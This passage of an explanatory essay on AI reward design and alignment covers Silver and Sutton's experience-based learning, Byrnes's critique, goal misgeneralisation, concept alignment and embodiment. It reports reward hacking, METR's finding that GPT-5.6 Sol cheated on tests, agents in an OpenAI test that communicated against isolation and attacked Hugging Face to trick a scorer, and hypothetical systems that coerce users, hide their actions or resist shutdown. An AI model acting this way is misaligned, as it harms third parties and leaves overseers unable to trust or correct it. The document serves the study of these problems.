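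Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to show the drawback of relying on existing judgement. A system trained 300 years ago to match experts' answers might have reasoned in Newton's terms, and matching them more closely would not have taken it further, whereas people made progress by running experiments. They also cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more through trial and error with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

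Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a proof that passes the checker is almost exactly what the mathematician wanted. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning's earlier successes were on closed problems with precisely defined rewards, such as board games. Defining a reward for a request like "improve my fitness" is much harder.

### Turning a request into measurements

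They suggest having a neural network compute the reward. It would take the system's interactions with the user and the environment as input, and choose or combine measurements to suit the user's goal. For a fitness goal, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the reward network would be retrained on those reports.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. They give no formula, but one way to write it is

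$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(m_t)\Big]$$

Here *m* stands for the measurements at each moment, and φ for the weights of the reward network, which turns the measurements into a reward *r*. At the lower level, the system looks for the policy π that earns the most reward. At the upper level, training adjusts φ so that the resulting policy gets the best feedback *U* from the user.

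Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fitness assistant starts with a daily reward of 1 for every thousand steps and 0.5 for every hour of sleep. A long run at five in the morning would lead to 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 14 + 2.5 = 16.5. A walk after work would lead to 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for a reward of 9 + 4 = 13. So the assistant recommends the run. After two weeks the user complains of exhaustion, and the upper level raises the reward for an hour of sleep to 2. The reward is now 14 + 10 = 24 for the run and 9 + 16 = 25 for the walk, so the assistant recommends the walk.

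A few complaints from the user changed how the assistant weighed every later reading from the fitness tracker. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of independent learning in this way.

Silver and Sutton also think that letting human feedback change a system's reward would make the system safer. In one thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They reply that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward long before that. People similarly revise the targets they set each other when someone games them. Silver and Sutton admit that this comes with "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that systems which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

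### A robot paid by the gram

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every gram of dirt it collects, and there are 100 grams of dirt on the floor. If the robot cleans the floor once, it earns 100 points. If it then tips the dirt out and collects it again three times, it earns 400 points in total. The floor ends up just as clean as after the first pass, but the owner has had to put up with four times as much vacuuming.

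The robot's scale is working perfectly, since every gram it recorded went into the bin. The fault is in what the reward counts. The amount of dirt collected is

$$C = D + S - L$$

where *D* is the dirt on the floor at the start, *S* is any dirt that lands there during the day and *L* is what remains at the end. The owner wants *L* to be small. As long as the robot can't affect *S*, each extra gram it collects leaves one gram less on the floor, and the reward works well. Once the robot can empty its own bin onto the floor, it can raise *C* by raising *S*, and *L* doesn't have to change at all.

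Being tied to real events and being tied to what people want are therefore separate properties of a signal. The gram count is always tied to real events, but it is tied to what the owner wants only if the robot is too limited to tip out its bin, so the same reward gets worse as the robot gets more capable. The reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had roughly the opposite fault, because it learned from people's preferences but never received the passage.

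If the company subtracted whatever the robot tips out, both routines would earn 100 points. But the robot could still earn 2,100 points by knocking over a plant pot and cleaning up its 2 kilograms of soil as well.

Feedback from the owner might help, as Silver and Sutton propose, but only if she knows what the robot did. If she comes home to a clean floor, she will be equally satisfied whether the robot scored 100 points or 400, so her feedback won't correct the reward network. She would have to see the robot tipping out its bin, or at least wonder why its battery was flat.

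### Why Byrnes thinks the plan would fail

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from reinforcement learning. He works on how to give such systems good motives, and thinks Silver and Sutton's plan would produce one that doesn't care whether its users live or die.

Byrnes objects that, in the fitness example, a system rewarded for steps counted on a wearable tracker could get more reward by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. A system rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, and the robot that tips out its bin is a mild case. In the worst case Byrnes describes, the system forces the user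 to exercise by threatening to kill them and stops them from switching it off.

Silver and Sutton would expect the user's feedback to rule these rewards out. Byrnes replies that feedback can only select among the rewards the network can express. Suppose the network can put different weights on 100 measurements. If every combination would lead a capable enough system to do something dangerous, the upper level has no safe combination to choose. Byrnes calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit". The user's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem either, because the system can influence that too, for example by frightening the user into giving good reports. Like *S* in the cleaning example, it works only while the system has no control over it.

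The argument depends mostly on the premise that *every* combination is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. The premise seems plausible for a system that can consider almost any plan, including threats, but is much less plausible for a fitness app that can only send messages.

Developers already deal with reward hacking by trial and error: they train a system, watch what it does, and change the reward and retrain if they don't like the result. In one of Byrnes's examples, a boat in a racing game collected points by going round in circles while on fire, and a developer could fix this by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course. *ROOT* (2026) automates much of this process for simulated and physical behaviour. Starting from a user's task, it identifies which physical signals matter and what might go wrong, writes a reward program, trains a policy on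 it, and revises the program based on the result. It also records failed attempts. The visual feedback comes from an AI model that processes video, so the search could presumably still miss anything the camera doesn't show.

Byrnes expects trial and error to keep working for quite a while and then fail badly. A system that plans well enough would treat the chance of being switched off like any other obstacle. It might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. The paperclip machine in Silver and Sutton's reply lets people correct its reward, but Byrnes thinks a very capable one would not let them.

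A developer could limit the danger by rewarding only what happens in the next hour, which would leave the system little reason to gather power for later. Byrnes accepts that this might help. But the developer would also give up long-term planning, one of the main things Silver and Sutton want from these systems.

He also explains why such a system would not come to care about people just by learning more about them. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that the man wants ice cream and that people who queue get some, but these facts don't make the observer want the man to be happy. In Byrnes's view, most people care about others because of inborn social drives, while language models are mostly kind because they picked up the behaviour from human text. A system that learned almost everything from rewards would have neither source of kindness, so someone would have to write a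 reward that made it kind. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists but says nobody knows how to write it.

Even a perfect reward would leave the problem that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Systems of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, like the value function that Physical Intelligence trained for laundry, and this estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would be intensely rewarding, but the person, who has never taken it, estimates that taking it would be bad. Refusing is good for the person, but a developer who predicts a system's behaviour from its reward could be wrong for the same reason.

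### Answers from the discussion

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought human feedback would prevent the behavior in his examples. Early in training, the commenter argued, a system is too weak to force anyone to praise it, so its clumsy attempts would get bad feedback and it would learn not to try. Byrnes replied that a chess program learns early that losing its queen is bad, but a good one still discovers positions where giving up the queen wins. Similarly, he argued, a system that explores well enough to run a company would return to strategies that had failed when it was weaker.

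The chess comparison shows that early lessons need not last, but it doesn't show that a system would return to coercion. That depends on how widely the system explores and whether coercion would increase its reward. The same reader suggested a less obvious failure that needs no coercion, in which the system learns to make proposals that people find convincing. Wen and colleagues tried to measure something very similar.

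Another reader was more hopeful, arguing that a system that fakes its results isn't much use to developers. Perhaps nobody can build an extremely capable system without first solving reward hacking, so the tools for making it safe would arrive along with the capability. Someone else replied that such fixes tend to work in the situations people test and fail in more extreme ones.

Byrnes guessed that the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came from a minor problem in its training, and that the big companies would soon correct it without any new ideas. He worried less about the models of the time than about later systems that would get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. His guess and the hopeful reader's answer both imply that newer models should cheat less, and there is now some evidence on whether they do.

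### A test score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in the time a person would need, at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

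METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a strategy that the task rules out. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how one scores those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
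|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it did not think the model was far more capable than its rivals. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both describe exactly the same behaviour. Both scores depend on events that took place in a computer, but only the stricter method also takes account of what the testers wanted the model to do.

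GPT-5.6 Sol came out more than a year after o3, so this counts against the idea that developers would soon have the problem under control. It doesn't show that cheating inevitably increases with capability. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and the tests can't show which part of training was responsible. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

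METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had noticed problems internally and told METR about them, which suggests that it would notice worse ones too. But METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. This is close to Byrnes's concern about trial and error. A developer that keeps removing the cheating it can see might end up with a model that doesn't cheat or one that cheats undetected.

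### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on a large number of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 of them began to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

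Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). He reports that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The test was an extreme case of a reward that misses its aim. Mistakes in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, so honest work could not have earned them a passing score. They also worked hard to satisfy a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. That effort is hard to explain unless they cared about the score they expected to get. Agents with solvable tasks might have had much less reason to behave this way.

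These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also inferred the motives of the agents they were studying partly from those agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain their behavior.

Both cases support Byrnes's claim that capable systems will exploit the gap between a measurement and its purpose. They offer less support for his prediction of a system that secretly plots against its users, because these agents seldom seemed to consider people. They also don't directly test Silver and Sutton's proposal, because the scorers were fixed rather than adjusted by users. An adjustable scorer would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem in time, and these agents had already attacked another company before anyone corrected them.

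The agents also don't seem to have misunderstood what people wanted. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway.

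## Why shared concepts are said to come before shared values

A system can also misunderstand what people want because its categories differ from theirs. Suppose a family asks a household robot to throw away waste paper but keep anything the children have made. If the robot puts a child's drawing and an old envelope in the same category, "paper with marks on it," it can't do what the family wants, even if pleasing the family is its only goal.

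In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that AI developers have to address concept alignment, which is agreement between a machine and people on the categories that describe a situation, before the machine can share people's values. They reason that what people value, and even what they are capable of valuing, depends on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation.

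*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) takes an example from child psychology. If someone pours equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, young children think the tall glass contains more juice, even if they watched the pouring. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about what a fair share is.

The adult can avoid the argument by using two identical glasses. To do this, the adult only needs to know that the child believes taller glasses hold more, not to share that belief. So the claim could mean that a machine has to see the world in the same categories as people do (the strong version), or only that it has to work out which categories people are using (the weak version). The mathematical part of Rane and colleagues' argument supports the weak version.

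### Working out what Alice wants

*Inverse* reinforcement learning (IRL) turns the usual problem round: it starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. A machine that has seen someone push aside their spinach at home can then expect them to avoid it in a restaurant. In its standard form, IRL uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

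Here *R* is a possible reward and ζ is the record of the person's actions. *P(R)* is how plausible that reward was beforehand, and *P(ζ | R)* is how likely someone with that reward is to act this way. To calculate *P(ζ | R)*, standard IRL assumes that the person plans well and knows how the world works. If someone stands in a bike lane without realising what it is, this method may infer that they want a bicycle to hit them.

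Rane and colleagues propose inferring the reward and the person's concepts together:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

The new term, $\tilde T$, is the person's *construal*, a simplified picture of what each action leads to. If rewards and construals are independent, the last factor is *P(R)* times *P($\tilde T$)*.

In one example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. She prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

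An example with invented numbers shows how the joint method avoids this mistake. Suppose Alice gets coffee in three towns. In the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always picks the restaurant when she thinks she can't reach the bakery.

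| Alice prefers | Alice's picture of the buildings | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | She can cut through some of them | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Bakery | She can't enter any of them | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | She can cut through some of them | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | She can't enter any of them | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Standard IRL uses only the rows in which Alice knows about the shortcuts. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.009/0.090, or 10%. The joint method uses all four rows. If these were equally likely beforehand, the probability is 0.909/1.09, or about 83%.

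Rane and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated walkers in three small mazes, where some blocks had notches that a walker could pass through. When a walker ignored the notches and could reach its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. When the walker used the notches, the two methods did about equally well.

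They also give an upper limit on how much worse a machine could do by ignoring the person's construal:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The number γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the last factor measures how far the person's picture of an action's results can be from the true results *T*. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, so misreading someone could lose a lot of reward in tasks with a long future. But the limit doesn't show that a large error occurs, and it is too loose to be informative about the mazes. With γ at 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the formula allows a gap of 180, but no two policies can differ by more than 20.

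### What people infer from the same routes

Rane and colleagues then showed the walkers' routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised they could pass through notches and which goal they preferred. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants were right about the preference. In the hard case, where the walker ignored the notches and mostly ended up at the less preferred goal, 70% were right. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, although each correlation is based on only four cases.

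The instructions told participants that a walker might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal could then seem out of reach. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use information about someone's concepts when they know it matters, but it is weaker evidence that they think of it unprompted.

The joint method had similar help, because the researchers told it which two construals were possible. Rane and colleagues concede that real situations have countless features, so a hard-coded list would not be enough. Alice also has an ordinary concept of a building and lacks only a fact about which ones are unlocked. The joint observer knows that fact and never adopts her picture of the town. It needs to be able to *represent* her picture, which is a weaker requirement than sharing it.

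### One reward, several goals

Mismatched concepts also cause trouble when developers set the reward themselves. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to connect the label "wolf" with the snow in the background of its wolf pictures. Its training examples fitted both the concept of a wolf and the concept of snow.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got a reward only for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

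This is goal misgeneralisation, the problem that Byrnes expects to remain even with a perfect reward. The agent kept its skills in a new situation but pursued a goal its designers hadn't intended, although the reward was correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn, much as a place on the table is easier for some robots to learn than an object. The network that chose the agent's moves had learned to head in a direction, while its other network, which estimated future reward, had learned to value a location.

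An agent's score can make the problem look smaller than it is. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random coin positions. A simple program that just moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%.

Fairly small changes to the training levels help. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. The agent had never seen a coin near the start during training, so it had learned something more general than the examples required.

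Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare examples may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages about 0.99, so training puts little pressure on it to change. In their experiments, the usual method of training on randomly drawn mazes produced this kind of failure until about 10% of the mazes had cheese away from the corner.

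Their remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, which is how far the policy π falls short of the best possible result in a maze θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret near 0 when the cheese is in the corner and near 1 when it is somewhere else. A program that searches for mazes with high regret will therefore keep giving it mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation. The practical versions worked when just 1% of mazes were unusual, and some worked with fewer, but they failed when such mazes were too rare to find or when the program estimated regret badly.

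The proof assumes that the reward is also correct in unusual cases. That is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze, but with a child's drawing on the back of an old envelope, someone would first have to decide whether it counts as waste paper, which is what the training was supposed to settle.

Without such examples, the result depends on what the network learns most easily. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually counted for more among 108 agents trained to find objects such as a red cross, with one or two targets in succession, and tested on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for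 each object, estimated from some of the pairs, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the others.

An agent trained to seek one object and then another also tended to keep valuing features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object. These results come from toy mazes, but developers also train language models in stages, so a concept learned early could affect what a model learns from a later reward.

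Researchers know much less about language models that carry out long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that checking each step of a model's reasoning helps the model, mostly in mathematics. It adds that nobody has shown that such checks would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. In CoinRun, for example, every step towards the end of a level can look sensible to someone who assumes that the agent is after the coin.

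### Grounded as what, and where?

It is hard to say whether the CoinRun agent's goal is grounded. The agent's states track the game well enough for it to avoid enemies, and its goal is a real direction in the game. In *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, Stuart Armstrong suggests the better question of what an agent's symbols are grounded *as*, and in which contexts.

In his view, a symbol is well grounded if the agent's model of it is reliable enough, across a wide variety of environments, to serve as evidence about the thing itself. A thermometer gives the right temperature in an ordinary room but the wrong one in direct sun. A meteorologist would notice the sun and move the thermometer or correct the reading, so the meteorologist's idea of temperature stays accurate. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's goal is well grounded as "the right-hand end" but works as "the coin"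 only in levels like those it trained on.

Armstrong's account is easier to test than Coelho Mollo and Millière's because it depends on how reliable the model is, while theirs depends on the history of a state. But it also has an odd consequence. If a creature felt fear and disgust together only when it was cold, an observer could treat this combination as the creature's concept of cold and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although the creature has no such concept. The observer might notice the mistake only when fear and disgust coincided for some other reason. People could similarly attribute to a machine a human concept that it doesn't have.

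*Value extrapolation partially resolves symbol grounding* applies the symbol grounding problem to human values. Armstrong imagines an AI trained on videos of happy people. The training is compatible with at least two goals, making people happy and making videos of happy people. He suggests that the AI keep both goals with diminishing returns, so that it gains less from each as it achieves more of it. The AI might then fill the universe with videos, but it would also make people happy.

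One commenter objected that a realistic AI would have so many possible goals that it would put very little weight on human happiness. If it gave equal weight to a thousand equally difficult goals and divided its effort evenly, only 0.1% of that effort would go towards making people happy. Another replied that many of the thousand would be variations on human happiness, so the share could be much larger. A third suggested building the AI to value the state of mind that causes a smile and to treat the smile only as evidence of it.

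Armstrong and colleagues tested a related idea in CoinRun. Their system was given 50 levels with randomly placed coins but no reward, and it produced two possible goals that fitted its training. It got the coin 65.4% of the time when it pursued the average of the two goals, and 71.7% of the time when a person chose between two pictures, one for each goal. Aligned AI, the company that owns the method, has kept the algorithm private. A game with two obvious candidate goals is also close to the easiest case of this problem.

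### Caring about things that sensors can't detect

A woman asks her robot to look after a mug that belonged to her father. If the robot breaks it and replaces it with an identical one, she may never find out, and pictures of the shelf will look the same. She has still lost what she cared about, because her wish depended on a fact about the mug's past that pictures don't show.

Researchers in AI safety call the general difficulty the *pointers problem*. One way to describe a person's choices is

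$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(Z) \mid a\,]$$

where *a* is an action, *u* measures what the person values, and *Z* stands for things in the person's model of the world, such as other people, their happiness and a father's mug. Nobody observes these things directly. People infer them from what they see and hear. They also want *Z* to be a certain way in reality, and would not settle for merely believing that it is. But *Z* is defined inside the person's model, and a machine with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to it.

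That leaves the machine with two poor options. If it plans with the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes about how the world works. If it plans with its own, more accurate model, the person's values may concern things that model doesn't contain. An extreme case is someone who leaves out food to keep the household ghosts happy, since an accurate model has no ghosts in it.

Some values can't be learned by observing people more closely. Most people would like strangers on the other side of the world to be happy, but if none of their choices affect those strangers, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can't infer that preference from their behavior, even when it takes their concepts into account.

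One suggestion is that the machine should learn how people revise their values when they stop believing in the things those values concern. A person who stops believing in ghosts might give up the wish to feed them, or decide that the wish was really about respect for the dead. The machine could follow whichever change the person would endorse on reflection. This seems sensible, but the machine would then have to learn another human concept, that of a good reason to change one's mind.

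### How different are machines' concepts?

These arguments matter less if capable models end up with our concepts anyway. A language model that reads "pass the butter" can usually work out which object the speaker means and that they don't want all the butter in the shop. Models have learned from text how people use "fair", "gift" and "promise", so developers may not have to teach them these concepts separately.

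Another reason for optimism is that many concepts may be natural for any learner. For example, someone who examines one tree learns a lot about others, so even an alien trying to predict what happens on Earth would find it useful to group trees together. Such concepts are often called *natural abstractions*.

There is some evidence for this in vision. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that they represented images using many of the same dimensions. These shared dimensions were also the ones that best matched activity in people's brains. According to the study *MAME*, people and vision models agree well on high-level features of images but differ in low-level processing. So the agreement may be greatest for features close to everyday concepts, where agreement matters most for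 concept alignment.

Chess offers evidence both that AI systems can share human concepts and that they can have concepts people lack. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) describes work on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It had never seen a human game, yet earlier studies found some human chess concepts in it. Kim and her colleagues then looked for concepts that people lacked. They discarded the 96% of candidates that they couldn't teach to another program, then showed grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the rest. All the grandmasters got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in new positions, some by a lot, but none learned every concept.

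Kim concludes that people should expand their own concepts as well as the machines'. She compares this to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment that grows slowly and is more than liking but less than love. A foreigner can learn what it means, but only with a lot of explanation about Korean culture. Many things people value are probably more like jeong than like trees, because they depend on human customs and relationships. A machine could predict most of the physical world without taking these into account.

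Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may match no human concept, since training selects those states under pressures very different from the ones that shaped human minds. Researchers could easily overlook such "alien" contents, because most tests measure how well a model matches a given human concept.

### Teaching a vision model which things are alike

If a model's concepts differ from ours, developers can try to change them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in its final version in November 2025. They started from a task in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the odd one out. Vision models were good at telling dog breeds apart but often missed broader relationships. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruit,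 apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

Collecting millions of human judgements would be expensive, so the researchers first adjusted one model to match a smaller set of existing judgements. They then used that model to judge a much larger set of pictures and trained other models on its answers. In the preprint, the original models agreed with people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time when the pictures came from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33%. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, and their representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. The trained models' agreement is higher than the 62% agreement among people, which is possible because taking the majority choice reduces the effect of individual differences.

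The training also improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where they learned a new category from one labelled picture, and raised it by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of deliberately difficult photographs. The adjusted models were less certain about the choices that took people longer.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had learned from text as well as images. These did about as well as the better unadjusted vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the adjusted ones. At that time, learning from text had not been enough to make models group pictures as people do, though newer models may have caught up.

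Similarity judgements capture only part of what a concept is for. Many people would pick the marble as the odd one out from a toy car, a marble and a teddy bear. They might pick both the marble and the car as unsafe for a baby if the car had loose wheels. People regroup the same objects as their purposes change, and a single set of distances between pictures can't represent every grouping.

### Having a concept and acting on it

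Sharing people's concepts would not make a system care about people, as Byrnes's example of the ice cream queue illustrates. Con artists usually understand trust well, because they need to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised the limits of their task and went ahead anyway, so recognising those limits more reliably would not have been enough to stop them.

Better concepts could even make a system with bad goals more dangerous. A system that understands what frightens or reassures people can use that knowledge to help or manipulate them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a similar concern about training that makes an agent's skills more reliable in new situations without doing the same for its goals.

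To use a concept a model already has, developers must either find it among the model's internal states or find training that reliably picks it out, and they must connect it to the model's goals. This is easier when the model separates concepts people want to keep apart. In CoinRun, a single choice between two pictures was enough to improve the agent's goal because the system already distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

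## Whether systems that pursue goals need a body

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved as if they had goals, though none of them had a body. Yet some of the best-known researchers in AI argue that a system will have limited success in pursuing goals unless it learns from more than text. They disagree about what else it must learn from, and they and their critics often treat three separate claims as one.

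Suppose someone asks a software agent to order a mug from a shop's website. The *information claim* is that the agent needs information about the things its goal involves, such as what the shop sells and what clicking "buy" does. The *feedback claim* is that it also needs to find out what its own actions did, for example that the shop declined the card. The *body claim* is that it needs to sense and act through a physical body.

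The claim that systems need a body to pursue goals has to mean that no system could become good at pursuing goals, or really be said to have any, without a body of its own. It can't mean that this agent needs hands for this job, since the shop's staff and a delivery driver do the physical work.

### Brooks's toy cars

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. He was attacking the same kind of program that worried Harnad, in which a central reasoner manipulates symbols and a separate module handles perception. The system he proposed instead would get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Typed input would not count, so this is a strong form of the claim that systems that pursue goals need a body.

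Brooks also thought such a system would have little use for symbols, because "the world is its own best model". A robot doesn't need a stored description of where the mug is if it can look, and what it sees will never be out of date.

He supported this with working robots. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was there, and a control program that fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. The program had three layers. The lowest steered the car away from obstacles and stopped it if something was too close in front, the middle one made it wander, and the top one made it follow anything that moved. No layer contained a rule for following at a distance, but the cars stayed a little way behind moving things because the top layer drew them towards a target and the lowest kept them from hitting it.

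Brooks also makes a more general argument from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, but people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings, since moving and sensing took nearly all of that time to evolve. He considers the objection that progress sped up because symbols had emerged, in which case engineers could skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He replies that robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones because the symbols didn't match the robots' sensors and motors.

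Engineers have since taken the route that Brooks advised against, building programs that write mathematical proofs before building a robot that can reliably clear a table. This supports his view that physical skills are harder than reasoning, but it counts against his view that reasoning has to be built on top of them. A defender could say that language models managed without physical skills only by learning from people whose ancestors had evolved them. That may well be true, but it would mean that a system needs the information in text written by people with bodies, rather than a body of its own.

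Oren Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, had already questioned the need for robots. Etzioni accepted the aim of studying complete agents in real environments, but pointed out that operating systems and databases are real environments too. Experiments in them are also cheaper than experiments with robots. He was mainly arguing about what researchers should work on, but his proposal shows that an agent can get feedback from its actions without a body.

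### Sutton's objection to text prediction

Sutton, who joined Silver in arguing for rewards based on results, makes a different criticism of language models in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says that something is intelligent if it can achieve goals, and that predicting the next token isn't a goal because it changes nothing outside the predictor. He argues that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has no ground truth to check its supposed knowledge against. A system that learns by reinforcement can be checked against its reward, and one that predicts physical events can be checked against what happens next.

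The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a language model will predict how a user is likely to respond if asked. Sutton replied that the model will answer the question but won't learn anything if the user then does something else. He also said that mimicking people who have a model of the world is different from building one.

That last point is too strong as a general rule. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves was only imitating, yet it built a representation of the board and used it to choose its predictions. Sutton's argument about goals also applies mainly to models trained only to predict text. He accepts that a system for mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a program can compute the consequences of a step, whereas it has to discover what happens in the physical world. A coding agent seems to fall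 in between, since it can't always compute in advance what a large program will do, but it can run the program and see.

By 2026, Sutton was emphasizing learning after training more. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company he has founded with his former student Javed, he objects that a language model's weights never change once people are using it. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

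Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their twenty years of reliable experience no longer applies, but they can replace what it taught them because they still get feedback and learn from it.

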